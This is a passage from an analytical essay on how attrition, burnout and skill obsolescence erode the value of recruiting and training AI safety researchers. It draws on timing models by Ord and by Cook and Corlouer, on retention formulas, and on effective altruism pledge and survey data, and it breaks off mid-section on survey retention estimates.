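# Attrition, burnout and career length in AI safety: how the field's human capital depreciates

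## What early recruitment is credited with, and how people leaving reduces it

AI safety is the technical research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Much of the field's effort goes into bringing in more people through university groups, fellowships and mentoring schemes. The argument for this is that an hour spent early on recruiting or training someone can yield many hours of research later, when the research may count for more. The gain depends on how long recruits stay and how well they work.

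### Ord's argument about timing

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes a careful version of the claim in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wanted to know when an hour of work does most to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Ord gives one reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

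Other considerations favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from correcting course sooner. Some research has to go through a long series of stages in order, though Ord was least sure how much weight this deserved. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer if it comes at the start. Some work also increases the amount of labour available later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Persuading other people to join the cause can do far better, at least until the people most inclined to join have done so. Ord wrote that an extra hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later on.

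Ord does not derive that figure. If an organiser spends 200 hours for each person who ends up in the field, a return of a hundred to one requires 20,000 hours of work from that person, or about eleven years at 1,800 hours a year. A recruit who leaves after two years supplies 3,600 hours, a return of eighteen to one. That is still a good return, provided the recruit would not have joined anyway, but it is less than a fifth of Ord's figure. Recruits who bring in further recruits can make up the difference, if those people stay.

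Ord concluded that the decade after 2014 should lean towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more of the direct research on particular risks coming later. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie about 25 to 35 years away, because a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and a subgroup of leading researchers gave 2050.

In his argument, self-improvement includes only things that make a lasting difference to someone's capacities and need little upkeep. He states no such condition for growth, but he adds that growth that will soon level off and then stay flat for a long time may be better thought of as self-improvement. A research field that recruits quickly and then settles at a steady size fits that description, so its body of researchers should also have to last and need little upkeep.

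Attrition, meaning people leaving AI safety work, makes both parts of the condition doubtful. A field's upkeep consists largely of finding and training replacements for people who leave. If a tenth of the remaining recruits left each year (a round number for illustration), about seven in every hundred would still be there after 25 years. Ord discusses the danger that a whole movement might collapse, and warns that growing too fast could make this more likely, but he gives no rate for the ordinary loss of individual people.

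Ord returned to the question in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median date for AI with transformative effects was now 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three years to a hundred. He lists training promising students in AI safety, completing a PhD and building a movement among the projects with large but slow benefits, and he accepts that most of these are worse than quicker options if only the next three years count. If transformative AI arrives sooner, fewer people will have left by the time their work matters most, but those who stay will have had less time to make their training worthwhile.

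His example of compounding growth is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He and William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. The value of the early work depends on how many of them still keep the pledge, which that total doesn't measure.

### The haste consideration and its critics

Matt Wage made a bolder version of this argument before Ord did, in *The haste consideration*, published in 2012 by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. He thought that most people, if they were strategic about it, could persuade one other person in less than two years to do at least as much good as they would do themselves. If so, resources for improving the world would be vastly more valuable the sooner one had them.

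Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* restates this as a rate of return. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, the annual return r satisfies (1 + r)^N = 2. If N is two, r is about 41 per cent. The naive version of the model implies that starting two years earlier doubles the number of committed altruists in the long run. The essay calls that conclusion much too optimistic.

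Nine years after Wage's essay, *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reported that nobody in the movement seemed to believe Wage's argument any more, and offered three explanations. First, growth levels off once the ideas have reached everyone open to them, so early outreach mostly makes a movement reach its full size sooner. (The later essay puts annual growth in effective altruism above 50 per cent around 2010 and at about 10 per cent by 2018–2020.) Second, each recruiter runs short of easy prospects, because close friends are easier to persuade than friends of friends. Third, recruits may not change their minds when their recruiter does.

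The essay reported signs of the same levelling-off in AI safety. But on the figures in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so its growth had not yet levelled off.

The point about recruits who do not change their minds is the closest to attrition, and a commenter, AGB, gave a good reply to it. Suppose that in 2015 someone spends a year recruiting instead of working on cause P, and expects this to produce two years of work by others. By 2020 the recruiter has decided that cause Q matters ten times as much, but only 25 per cent of the recruits have also moved to Q. The recruiter now expects six months of work on Q instead of two years. Those six months are worth five years on P, so recruiting still did five times as much good as a year of direct work on P. With these numbers, recruiting does more good than direct work if more than 5 per cent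 of the recruits move to Q. The essay's author accepted much of this, but replied that in practice recruits change their views only a little, and still considered recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty.

AGB's arithmetic applies equally to people who leave altogether. It depends on the tenfold difference in value between the earlier and later work. Without that difference, the break-even share rises from 5 per cent to 50. Ord's guess about nearsightedness, that research done now may be worth less than a tenth of research done later, implies a difference of about that size. Anyone who accepts this guess can therefore favour recruiting early despite heavy attrition. If present research is instead worth nearly as much as later research, most recruits need to stay for early recruitment to be worthwhile.

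### Human capital and how it depreciates

Economists use the term human capital for the skills, knowledge and working relationships that make a person productive. Like a machine, human capital takes investment to build, stays useful for years and depreciates, meaning it loses some of its value each year.

A physics graduate might spend two years learning interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. By the end, she can run the standard experiments and has learned things that no course teaches, such as which results tend to fail when rechecked. She also has colleagues who will read her drafts and a supervisor who trusts her with a project. The field has spent money on her stipend and used her supervisor's time, and it hopes for perhaps twenty years of research in return. It can lose that return in three ways.

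If she leaves for a job at a bank in her fourth year, her contribution stops at once. She keeps most of her skills for a while and could come back, but each year away makes her return less likely and less useful.

A recruit may stay in her job but work below capacity. Burnout is the obvious cause, but a bad manager or an unsuitable role would have the same effect. Staff counts don't capture this loss because she is still employed.

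A researcher's skills may also go out of date, even if she stays in the field and works as hard as ever, because her methods suit a kind of model that nobody builds any more. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord notes that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and the transformer design they run on did not exist. Anyone who trained in 2016 on that year's techniques has had to learn a great deal since. Nearsightedness affects training as well as research, since whoever designs a curriculum has to guess which skills the problem will call for. Ord's remedy in 2014 was to build up resources that can serve many purposes. By that standard, training in statistics and experimental method should stay useful longer than expertise in one technique.

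These losses compound. If 70 per cent of a group remain after some years, work at 90 per cent of capacity and have skills worth 80 per cent of their original value, about half the group's original human capital is left, although counting only the leavers would show a loss of 30 per cent. Burnout often comes before departure, so adding separate estimates of the two can overstate the loss by counting some of it twice. People who stay also keep learning, so a researcher who leaves in her tenth year takes away more than she would have in her second, a difference that a single attrition rate does not show.

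### Leaving a job, leaving the field and moving to capabilities work

Staff turnover is a poor measure of attrition from the field. If an interpretability researcher moves from a charity to a government institute, the field loses only the months she needs to settle in and whatever her old team could do only with her there. Issa Rice's *AI Watch*, a public database of people and organisations connected with AI safety, links the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with ten organisations and the researcher Ryan Carey with five. Counting every job ending as attrition would record careers like these as a series of losses to the field.

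Leaving the field means no longer working on AI safety for any employer, whether by taking a job at a bank, switching to another cause or stopping work altogether. Departures are hard to confirm because, on the day someone checks, a researcher between grants looks the same as one who has left for good.

People also leave AI safety when they move into capabilities work, which mainly aims to make AI systems more powerful, even if they stay at the same company and use the same skills. This may be worse for the field than losing them to a bank, because they now use their training to speed up the technology they learned to make safe. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether someone has made this move, because some projects serve both purposes and a title such as "research engineer" doesn't show which kind of work the person does.

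### The missing census, and why effective altruism stands in for it

Measuring attrition properly would require listing everyone who entered AI safety in a given year and regularly checking what each of them did afterwards. No such public census appears to exist.

*AI Watch* comes closest to tracking who leaves AI safety. Its last update, in June 2024, listed 9,061 positions, but about two thirds of them (6,172) have no known end date. A missing date may mean that the person still holds the job, or only that nobody found out when it ended. The database also doesn't classify how 8,149 of the positions relate to AI safety, so it can't be used to distinguish people who left safety work from people who never did any. According to its *About* page, the people still missing from the database include former staff of the main organisations, which will make retention look better than it is. The site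 will also consider removing people whose details are not public elsewhere, and its example of a good reason is that someone is leaving the field for a career in mental health.

Headcounts have a different weakness because they show only net growth. The 2025 growth analysis estimates full-time equivalents for each organisation and finds that technical safety staff grew by about 21 per cent a year, after losses. The field could grow at that rate by hiring 26 per cent and losing 5, or by hiring 41 per cent and losing 20, and recruitment would be worth much less in the second case. The analysis also lists technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, as closed in 2024 with ten posts, and adds an entry for advocacy at the same institute with five. A headcount cannot show whether any of the ten researchers moved to advocacy, found other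 safety work or left the field.

*Where do AI safety fellows go* uses LinkedIn profiles to look at 647 individual alumni of nine fellowships. It covers perhaps a third to a half of all alumni at a single point in time, and it leaves open what share were still in the field one, two or three years later.

Effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010, has kept better long-run records of its members than AI safety has, including a pledge list that goes back to 2009 and a series of community surveys. The two overlap heavily in people and funders. Effective altruists use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and many have settled on reducing the risks from advanced AI.

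Using attrition from effective altruism to estimate attrition from AI safety can mislead in either direction. It can overstate the field's losses, because people who leave the movement may continue AI safety research for decades. It can also understate them, because someone who left AI safety for animal welfare may still keep the pledge and answer the movement's surveys.

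## Timing models that include depreciation

Nobody can say what AI safety's attrition rate is without a census, but researchers can work out how much the rate matters, usually with timing models. These models compare spending money or labour now with spending it later, when nobody knows when a risk will arrive. A few also assume that the results of past spending depreciate.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for preferring early work on existential risks, all else being equal, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably be working on these risks later. These reasons apply most directly to research that is useful as soon as it is finished. The benefits of training come over the following years, so its value also depends on how much of it lasts.

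### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, presents the most detailed timing model for AI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence and how much to keep invested, to make it as likely as possible that AGI goes well when it arrives.

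The research stock, R, contains technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI models that the funder's side controls. The influence stock, I, is the degree of control that side has over how others develop AI, whether through personal contacts or through legislation. If M is the funder's money, x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, the three quantities change as follows under the default settings:

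- Money: dM/dt = rM − x − y
- Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: dI/dt = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Spending reduces the funder's money, and what remains grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls gradually towards 8.5%. The small exponents on x and y make returns diminish steeply, so doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the research that a year's spending produces, and doubling the influence budget adds 15% to the growth of influence. The model includes the factor I^0.3 because existing influence makes further influence cheaper. The factor c falls over time as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers.

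The last term in each of the lower two lines is depreciation. By default, research loses 3% of its value a year, a half-life of 23 years. Influence loses 25%, a half-life of 2.8 years. (The published equation for influence subtracts a negative number, which would make influence grow, but the half-life beside it shows that Cook and Corlouer meant a loss.)

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. Each can partly substitute for the other, but a large amount of one doesn't fully make up for having none of the other. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and applies a discount of 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest sum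 across all years.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate in 2022 was at most 3%. The best rate depended mostly on when AGI would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. In the hard case, where AGI would have a 4% chance of going well if it arrived immediately, the best average rate for 2022–2030 was about 35% if the median arrival date was 2030, 8% if it was 2040 and 5% if it was 2050. In the easy case, where that chance was 25%, the rates were about 25%, 18% and 15%.

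The hard case varies more because of the S-shaped curve. A funder on the flat lower part gains little from modest spending. With decades left, the funder does better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part, but with only a few years left it has no time to save.

Compared with spending 4% of capital a year forever, the best schedule improved the result by 39% in the medium-difficulty case with a 2030 median, but by under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These results depend on about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook, who made the estimates, wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

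### Where people leaving would enter the equations

None of the equations has a variable for the number of people. The 3% loss of research is the closest to attrition, because the research stock includes skilled researchers. But Cook and Corlouer based that figure on how long research stays useful, not on how often researchers leave. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of today's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050, and converted the guess into a yearly rate.

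The conversion understates the annual loss because it spreads the decline over 38 years, although 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, the same guesses imply a loss of 4% to 16% a year. The default of 3% is therefore low even as an estimate of how fast that research goes out of date, without counting people who leave. Other kinds of research may last longer than work on language models, which could justify a lower figure for the whole stock.

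Adding attrition would raise the depreciation rate. If researchers made up half the stock and left at 10% a year, while the other half lost 3% a year, the stock would initially lose 6.5% a year. That is within the 1% to 20% range that Cook and Corlouer thought plausible.

Suppose the funder starts with no research and spends the same amount every year for ten years. At a 3% loss rate, the final stock equals 8.6 years' worth of new research. At 10%, it equals 6.3 years' worth, or 27% less. Because returns diminish so steeply, the funder would have to spend about 2.8 times as much each year to reach the same final stock at the 10% rate.

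A higher loss rate might also change the best time to spend. In the model, money earns interest while research decays, so faster decay is a reason to save money and buy research closer to AGI's arrival. But Cook and Corlouer found that a funder may do best to spend heavily at once if influence decays quickly and research is a poor substitute for it. This is probably because influence bought now helps only if AGI comes soon, and maintaining influence until a late arrival would cost too much.

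The 25% loss of influence could also include some departures. If a laboratory's safety lead leaves, outside researchers may lose their best contact there. But the reasons given for the figure are that particular laboratories become less important and new ones appear. The 2% discount rate can't replace either loss rate, because it reduces the value of a good outcome in later years, and a researcher's resignation doesn't make a safe outcome in 2050 worth less.

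The model also depreciates everything in a stock by the same percentage each year, regardless of how long people have been in their jobs or how hard they are working, so it can't represent burnout from overwork or a wave of departures after a funding cut. It assumes that money grows smoothly too, though the calculation of the funder's starting capital counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion in October 2022, a month before his company FTX collapsed.

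Cook and Corlouer tested changes to the discount rate, the growth of money, the starting budget, diminishing returns and several other inputs, but not to depreciation by itself. A later run drew nearly all the inputs at random, including the loss rates. In that run, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The advice to spend more than 3% therefore held up when depreciation varied along with the other inputs, though the run used few samples and doesn't isolate the effect of depreciation.

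### Building capacity or spending it

An alternate version of the model replaces money with capacity, K, a stock that includes skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. A community can let its capacity grow or use it for work that reduces risk directly, which Cook and Corlouer call crunching. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) gives training and hiring as examples of building capacity and suggests that this version suits individuals and teams better than the main one.

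If x is the rate of crunching and C is the stock of direct work it produces, the equations are:

- Capacity: dK/dt = rK − x
- Direct work: dC/dt = c · x^0.3 − 0.5C

Capacity grows 40% a year at first and 20% a year later. Direct work might mean adding a safety technique to a current AI system or asking a policymaker for a favour. It goes out of date quickly, with about 61% of its value left after one year and 37% after two.

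Because capacity grows and direct work loses value over time, a community should do most of its direct work around the time it expects AGI. Cook and Corlouer found that with a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, it should spend no more than about 3% of its capacity a year in the near term. With a median of 2030, the figure was 5–10%. They assumed a very small probability of AGI in the first few years, and a higher one would have raised these rates.

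Cook compared the best schedule for a median date of 2027 with the best one for 2039. Switching from the wrong schedule to the right one raised the discounted chance of success by 18% or 45%, depending on which date was correct. Changing confidence in the early date by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

This version is more favourable to training than the main model, and more sensitive to attrition. It has no separate term for people leaving, and the 50% loss applies to finished work, so departures can only affect the result by lowering the growth rate of capacity. If capacity would grow at 40% a year with nobody leaving, and a tenth of it leaves each year, it grows at 30%. After five years of continuous growth at these rates, it would be 4.5 times its original size instead of 7.4 times, which would make waiting less attractive.

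The alternate model also treats capacity as used up when a community crunches. This is reasonable for favours and goodwill. But researchers who work flat out for six months are normally still there afterwards and may have learned something, and Cook acknowledges that many crunch-like activities may also build capacity. If the pace burns researchers out, treating their capacity as used up is closer to the truth.

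### How much service one recruit provides

The loss from attrition is easier to see with a single recruit. Suppose people leave at a constant rate δ, so that the chance of a recruit still being in the field after t years is e^(−δt). Adding up that chance over a horizon of D years, the time in which safety work can still affect the outcome, gives the expected years of service:

∫ e^(−δt) dt from 0 to D = (1 − e^(−δD)) / δ

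This expression also gave the 8.6 and 6.3 years' worth of research above, because the mathematics is the same for steady spending on a decaying stock and for a recruit with a steady chance of leaving. The table shows its results for three horizons and three attrition rates. The 4.5% rate is an estimate for the effective altruism community, and the other two are round numbers for comparison.

| Horizon | No attrition | 4.5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
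|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 24 years | 24.0 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

With two years left, even a 20% attrition rate reduces a recruit's service by about a sixth. Over ten years the same rate removes more than half of it, and over 24 years nearly four fifths. The loss is smaller over a short horizon because there is less time for anyone to leave, and because someone who does leave has fewer useful years left. When δD is small, attrition removes roughly δD²/2 years of service, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the years lost.

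At long horizons, service per recruit approaches a ceiling of 1/δ, which is five years if 20% of people leave each year and 22 years if 4.5% do. At the 20% rate, extending the horizon from ten years to 24 adds only about eight months of service per recruit.

The formula treats departures as continuous. If exactly a fifth of the remaining people leave each year, the continuous rate is about 22%, and the ten-year figure is 4.0 instead of 4.3. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate.

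A training delay reduces a recruit's expected service more than attrition does. If a recruit needs T years of training before doing useful work and may leave during that time at the usual rate δ, their expected service by the horizon D is (e^(−δT) − e^(−δD)) / δ. With a two-year horizon and one year of training, this is 0.93 years at 4.5% attrition and 0.74 at 20%. Training removes about half the recruit's service in either case, and attrition removes much less. A two-year training programme with a two-year horizon yields no useful work before the horizon.

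If nobody left, two years of training would reduce a recruit's service over a ten-year period from ten years to eight. With 20% annual attrition, it reduces expected service from 4.3 years to 2.7. The proportional loss is larger with attrition because training takes up the first two years, when recruits are most likely to still be in the field.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which is questionable. Suppose half of a group leaves at 30% a year and the other half at 3%. Someone who watched the group for its first few months would see a rate of about 16.5% and predict an average of 4.9 years of service over a ten-year horizon. The actual average would be 5.9 years, because the people most likely to leave go early and the rest stay for a long time. The gap grows over 24 years, with a predicted average of 5.9 years and an actual average of 10.2. Attrition measured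 in the first year or two after training can therefore lead to large underestimates of long careers.

The other assumption is that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens. Ord's argument for early recruitment is that work will count for more later. If so, attrition does more damage than the table shows. In the extreme case where only the last year matters, recruitment's value depends on the share of recruits still in the field at the end. After ten years, that share is 64% at an annual attrition rate of 4.5% and 14% at 20%. After 24 years, the shares are 34% and under 1%.

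### Forecasts behind the horizons

Forecasts published in 2026 differ enough that both the two-year and the 24-year rows are worth considering, though they are not forecasts of the same thing. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Two years at that pace would multiply the length by 40 to 64, turning a day's work into two or three months' work. If a system could reliably do research projects of that length, it might take over much of what a new recruit would do, making a horizon of about two years reasonable for some kinds of work. This horizon is an inference from the trend, which may not continue.

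*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports when specialists and people with strong forecasting records expect AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave a date of 2050, which is 24 years away, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI could change safety research long before it met that standard. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to treat 24 years as a long estimate.

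The ten-year row falls between the two and is close to Ord's median of 2038. Neither the doubling time nor the AGI date is strictly a value for D. Human safety work could lose most of its influence before AGI if AI systems take over the research. It could also keep some influence after AGI if people still have to decide how to use those systems.

A fixed horizon also ignores uncertainty about the date. Suppose instead that the outcome is settled at a constant yearly rate h, so that the date is uncertain but has a known median. Expected service is then 1/(δ + h), where δ is the attrition rate. For a median of two years, h is about 35%, and raising attrition from 4.5% to 20% reduces expected service from 2.6 years to 1.8, a loss of 28%, compared with 14% when the horizon is fixed at two years. Someone who expects AGI soon but isn't certain should therefore worry about attrition more than the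 two-year row suggests, because the recruits would be needed for longer if AGI arrived later than forecast.

### Recruits who bring in other recruits

The models so far assume that each recruit supplies only their own labour. *How valuable is movement growth?*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Project, compares movement building with direct work by tracking how aware people are of a movement and how inclined they are towards it. Its premise is that movement building can be very important for a young movement but can't always be better than direct work, since somebody eventually has to do the work. How soon direct work becomes the better choice depends partly on how many recruits stay to recruit others.

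Suppose each member, including new ones, brings in 0.25 people a year. A group that loses members at an annual rate δ then grows by a factor of e^((0.25 − δ)D) over D years.

| Attrition | Size after 10 years, as a multiple of the start | Total years of work per original member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 44.7 |
| 4.5% a year | 7.8 | 33.0 |
| 10% a year | 4.5 | 23.2 |
| 20% a year | 1.6 | 13.0 |

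The final group is 36% smaller with 4.5% attrition than with none, and 86% smaller with 20%. Total years of work is a fairer basis for comparison with the single recruit, because the earlier table measured it. Attrition of 20% cut the single recruit's ten years of service to 4.3, a loss of 57%, but it cuts the group's total by 71%. Compounding makes the group's loss larger because when a member leaves, the group loses their future work and that of everyone they would have recruited, directly or indirectly.

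If there is no time limit, each member recruits an average of 0.25/δ people before leaving. That is between five and six people at 4.5% attrition and 1.25 at 20%. If the recruitment rate fell by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.2, a group with 20% attrition would stop growing, while one with 4.5% would still grow 4.7-fold in ten years. A field with high turnover therefore has little protection against a few bad years for recruitment.

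Steady exponential growth can't last, for the reasons critics of the haste consideration gave. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021), a project mentored by the economist Phil Trammell, describes what happens when growth slows. In this model, a movement has labour and capital, which it can put into direct work or recruiting. Labour depreciates as members leave or die. The discount rate separately includes the risk that the movement as a whole drifts from its values.

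Sempere found that a patient movement, meaning one whose discount rate is low compared with its investment returns, eventually reaches a constant size if returns to recruiting diminish fast enough. Its spending keeps growing, and nearly all of it eventually goes to either recruitment or direct work, whichever better makes up for scarce labour. Sempere calls the case where nearly all of it goes to recruitment "Ponzi-esque".

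Attrition helps determine the size at which a field levels off, because arrivals equal departures when size is constant. A field that can attract 100 new people a year, however much it spends, settles at about 2,200 members if 4.5% leave annually, 1,000 if 10% leave and 500 if 20% leave. Halving attrition doubles the eventual size, as doubling the intake would. The benefit takes longer to appear in a young field that is still growing quickly.

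Sempere lists the rate of value drift among the uncertain inputs that the results depend on, and treats all members as identical. Losing a founder who recruits dozens of people would do far more damage than losing someone who recruits nobody, and neither model captures this.

### Growth figures that already include departures

It is easy to count attrition twice when using these formulas. The 0.25 in the compounding example is a gross recruitment rate, which counts arrivals but not departures. Headcounts show only net growth, so the 21% annual growth rate from the 2025 headcount of technical staff already accounts for attrition.

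The figure of 21% annual growth already accounts for people who left, so subtracting attrition from it would count them twice. With an assumed attrition rate of 20% a year, that mistake would reduce growth to 1% a year, and the field would multiply by 1.1 over ten years instead of 6.7. If 20% did leave each year, about half the recruits would be replacing them, which would make the growth more expensive to sustain but wouldn't change the growth that had already happened.

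If you set the growth rate of capacity in Cook and Corlouer's alternate model from the observed growth of a community, that rate already accounts for departures. The main model needs a loss term because it builds its stocks from past spending, an estimated $198 million on research and $167 million on influence. Money spent on training someone in 2016 stays in the total even if they left in 2018.

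Estimating the value of one additional recruit also requires an attrition rate, however fast the field is growing, because net growth doesn't show whether that recruit will stay or leave.

### Skills that go out of date

People who stay in the field can still lose part of the value of their training. Labour economists have studied this for decades, mainly through wages. *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) models a worker who divides time between earning and learning while existing skills depreciate. The worker invests most in learning when young, because there are more years left to benefit from it, and less as retirement approaches. Similar reasoning applies to the whole field of AI safety if only a few useful years remain, since a 25-year-old would then have as little reason to begin a long course of training as someone about to retire.

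If a recruit's skills lose value at rate s and she never renews them, the expected value of her service follows the earlier formula with δ + s in place of δ. If attrition and obsolescence are both 10%, the figures in the 20% column apply, and she provides the equivalent of 4.3 fully effective years out of ten.

People can renew their skills and recover some that they have lost. In *Interrupted Work Careers* (1982), Jacob Mincer and Haim Ofek studied women in the United States who left paid work and later returned. The women earned less on their return than when they had left, especially after longer breaks, but their wages then rose quickly. Mincer and Ofek concluded that rebuilding old skills takes less effort than learning them for the first time. If this holds in AI safety, a former researcher who comes back after two years is worth more than a newcomer, and counting every departure as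 permanent overstates the loss. But most of the women were returning to occupations that had changed slowly, and an AI researcher who was away from 2023 to 2026 would have more to catch up on.

Technical careers offer a closer comparison to AI safety. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (David Deming and Kadeem Noray, 2020) uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' skill requirements change in each occupation. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large earnings advantage over other graduates, but it shrinks rapidly as they gain experience. Deming and Noray's explanation is that experienced workers learn on the job, but their older skills lose value while new graduates arrive with the latest ones.

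They also found that these graduates tend to move out of fast-changing occupations as their careers go on. Obsolescence can therefore cause attrition, so a model that estimates the two separately and adds them may count some losses twice. Wages are also an imperfect guide to research because they reflect what employers will pay for. An experienced safety researcher may be valuable for knowing which ideas have already failed, which job advertisements seldom mention.

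AI systems that do research tasks could make human skills obsolete much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. Even so, skills such as writing experiment code or running standard tests may lose value within a year or two of being learned.

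If that raised a recruit's rate of obsolescence from 3% a year to 20%, with attrition at 10%, her expected service over ten years would fall from the equivalent of 5.6 fully effective years to 3.2. Over two years it would fall only from 1.8 to 1.5. The rise to 20% is illustrative because nobody has measured how quickly safety researchers' skills lose value.

Some skills may hold their value better, or gain value from the same change. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both, but the original authors rejected the results. Two cases are very few, and newer systems may do better, but the findings suggest that choosing a sound method and recognising a bad result were still scarce abilities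 in mid-2026. A researcher who has these abilities can now get far more engineering done, so each year she stays may be worth more, and her departure would be a greater loss to the field.

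## Membership records and repeated surveys of the effective altruism community

In 2020, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the 2,000 or so people most involved in effective altruism were leaving at a rate of 4.5% a year, which would mean losing a fifth of them in five years. He had reviewed pledge records, a community survey and several lists of people whom he and his colleagues knew. The results ranged from no dropout in two years to 64% in five, largely because the lists covered different kinds of people and counted different things as leaving.

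### Giving What We Can's pledge records

The longest series comes from Giving What We Can, which has published a table of people who took its 10% pledge between 2009 and 2023 and have not withdrawn it. The table gives the share of each yearly intake who recorded a donation in each year after pledging. Of the 394 people who pledged in 2014, 224 (57%) recorded a donation in their first year and 164 (42%) in their second. The number fell to 117 (30%) five years after pledging and 104 (26%) after nine years.

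In later intakes, a larger share of members record a donation in their first year, but that share then falls faster. In the 2020 intake, 71% recorded a donation in the first year and 37% did so three years later. The first-year share is higher partly because more new members now give through the organisation's own website, which logs donations automatically. Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, plotted an earlier version of the data and found that after the first sharp drop, about 2–6% of the remaining reporters stopped reporting each year.

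Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to the intakes from 2013 onwards. The share recording a donation t years after pledging is

P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52^t

In the fitted curve, 59% of members record a donation in the first year, the part above 28% roughly halves every year, and 28% carry on indefinitely. Whitfield assumes that this floor lasts for 35 years, until a typical member retires. There is some reason to doubt this, because all five intakes from 2014 to 2018 were already below 28% in the latest year of data, at between 23% and 27%. If losses continued at 4% a year after the fifth year, the average member would record donations in about seven of those 35 years, instead of the ten that the fitted curve implies.

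Few people formally resign from Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Only 103 of roughly 9,000 pledges ended in 2023 and 2024 combined, so counting only resignations would put attrition at well under 1% a year. Giving What We Can's 2014 analysis also counted people who had stopped answering its messages. It found that 1.7% of members left each year and 4.7% went silent, and it put the total who stopped donating at 5.8%. In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford calculated that about 74% would remain after five years at this rate, but considered the figure probably too high because it extrapolates a single year's trend over five.

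Recording a donation is optional, so the 30% figure could be too low. Several people who commented on Kaufman's charts said they kept the pledge without reporting it, including one who had barely reported in ten years. To find out how common this was, Whitfield's team surveyed members who had no recorded donations in 2023, and 28 of the 48 who answered said they had given. But only about 10% of the members with no recorded donations replied, compared with 37% of the others in the survey.

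The team then followed up with 50 of the people who had not replied, by email and in half the cases on LinkedIn. Six reported how much they had donated to highly effective charities in 2023, and all six said zero. Two more said they had given something but named no amount. If the six are typical of those who ignored the first survey, only about 40% of all members gave to such charities that year. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between the two sets of answers is larger than chance would easily explain, and is a clear case of non-response bias, in which the people who answer differ from those who don't. Most of those who replied to the second survey planned to give again or said they had no income, so some of those who stopped giving may resume.

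### Why one survey gave both 16% and 60%

The EA Survey, run most years since 2014, is an open questionnaire for people in the effective altruism community. Wildeford, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used it to estimate retention in two ways and got answers that differ almost fourfold.

The first method matched email addresses. Of the people who took the 2015 survey, called themselves effective altruists and gave an address, 16% appeared in the 2017 survey under the same address and 15% in the 2018 survey. To count as retained, a person had to stay involved, notice the new survey, fill it in and give the same email address as before, so people who were still involved could be counted as dropouts.

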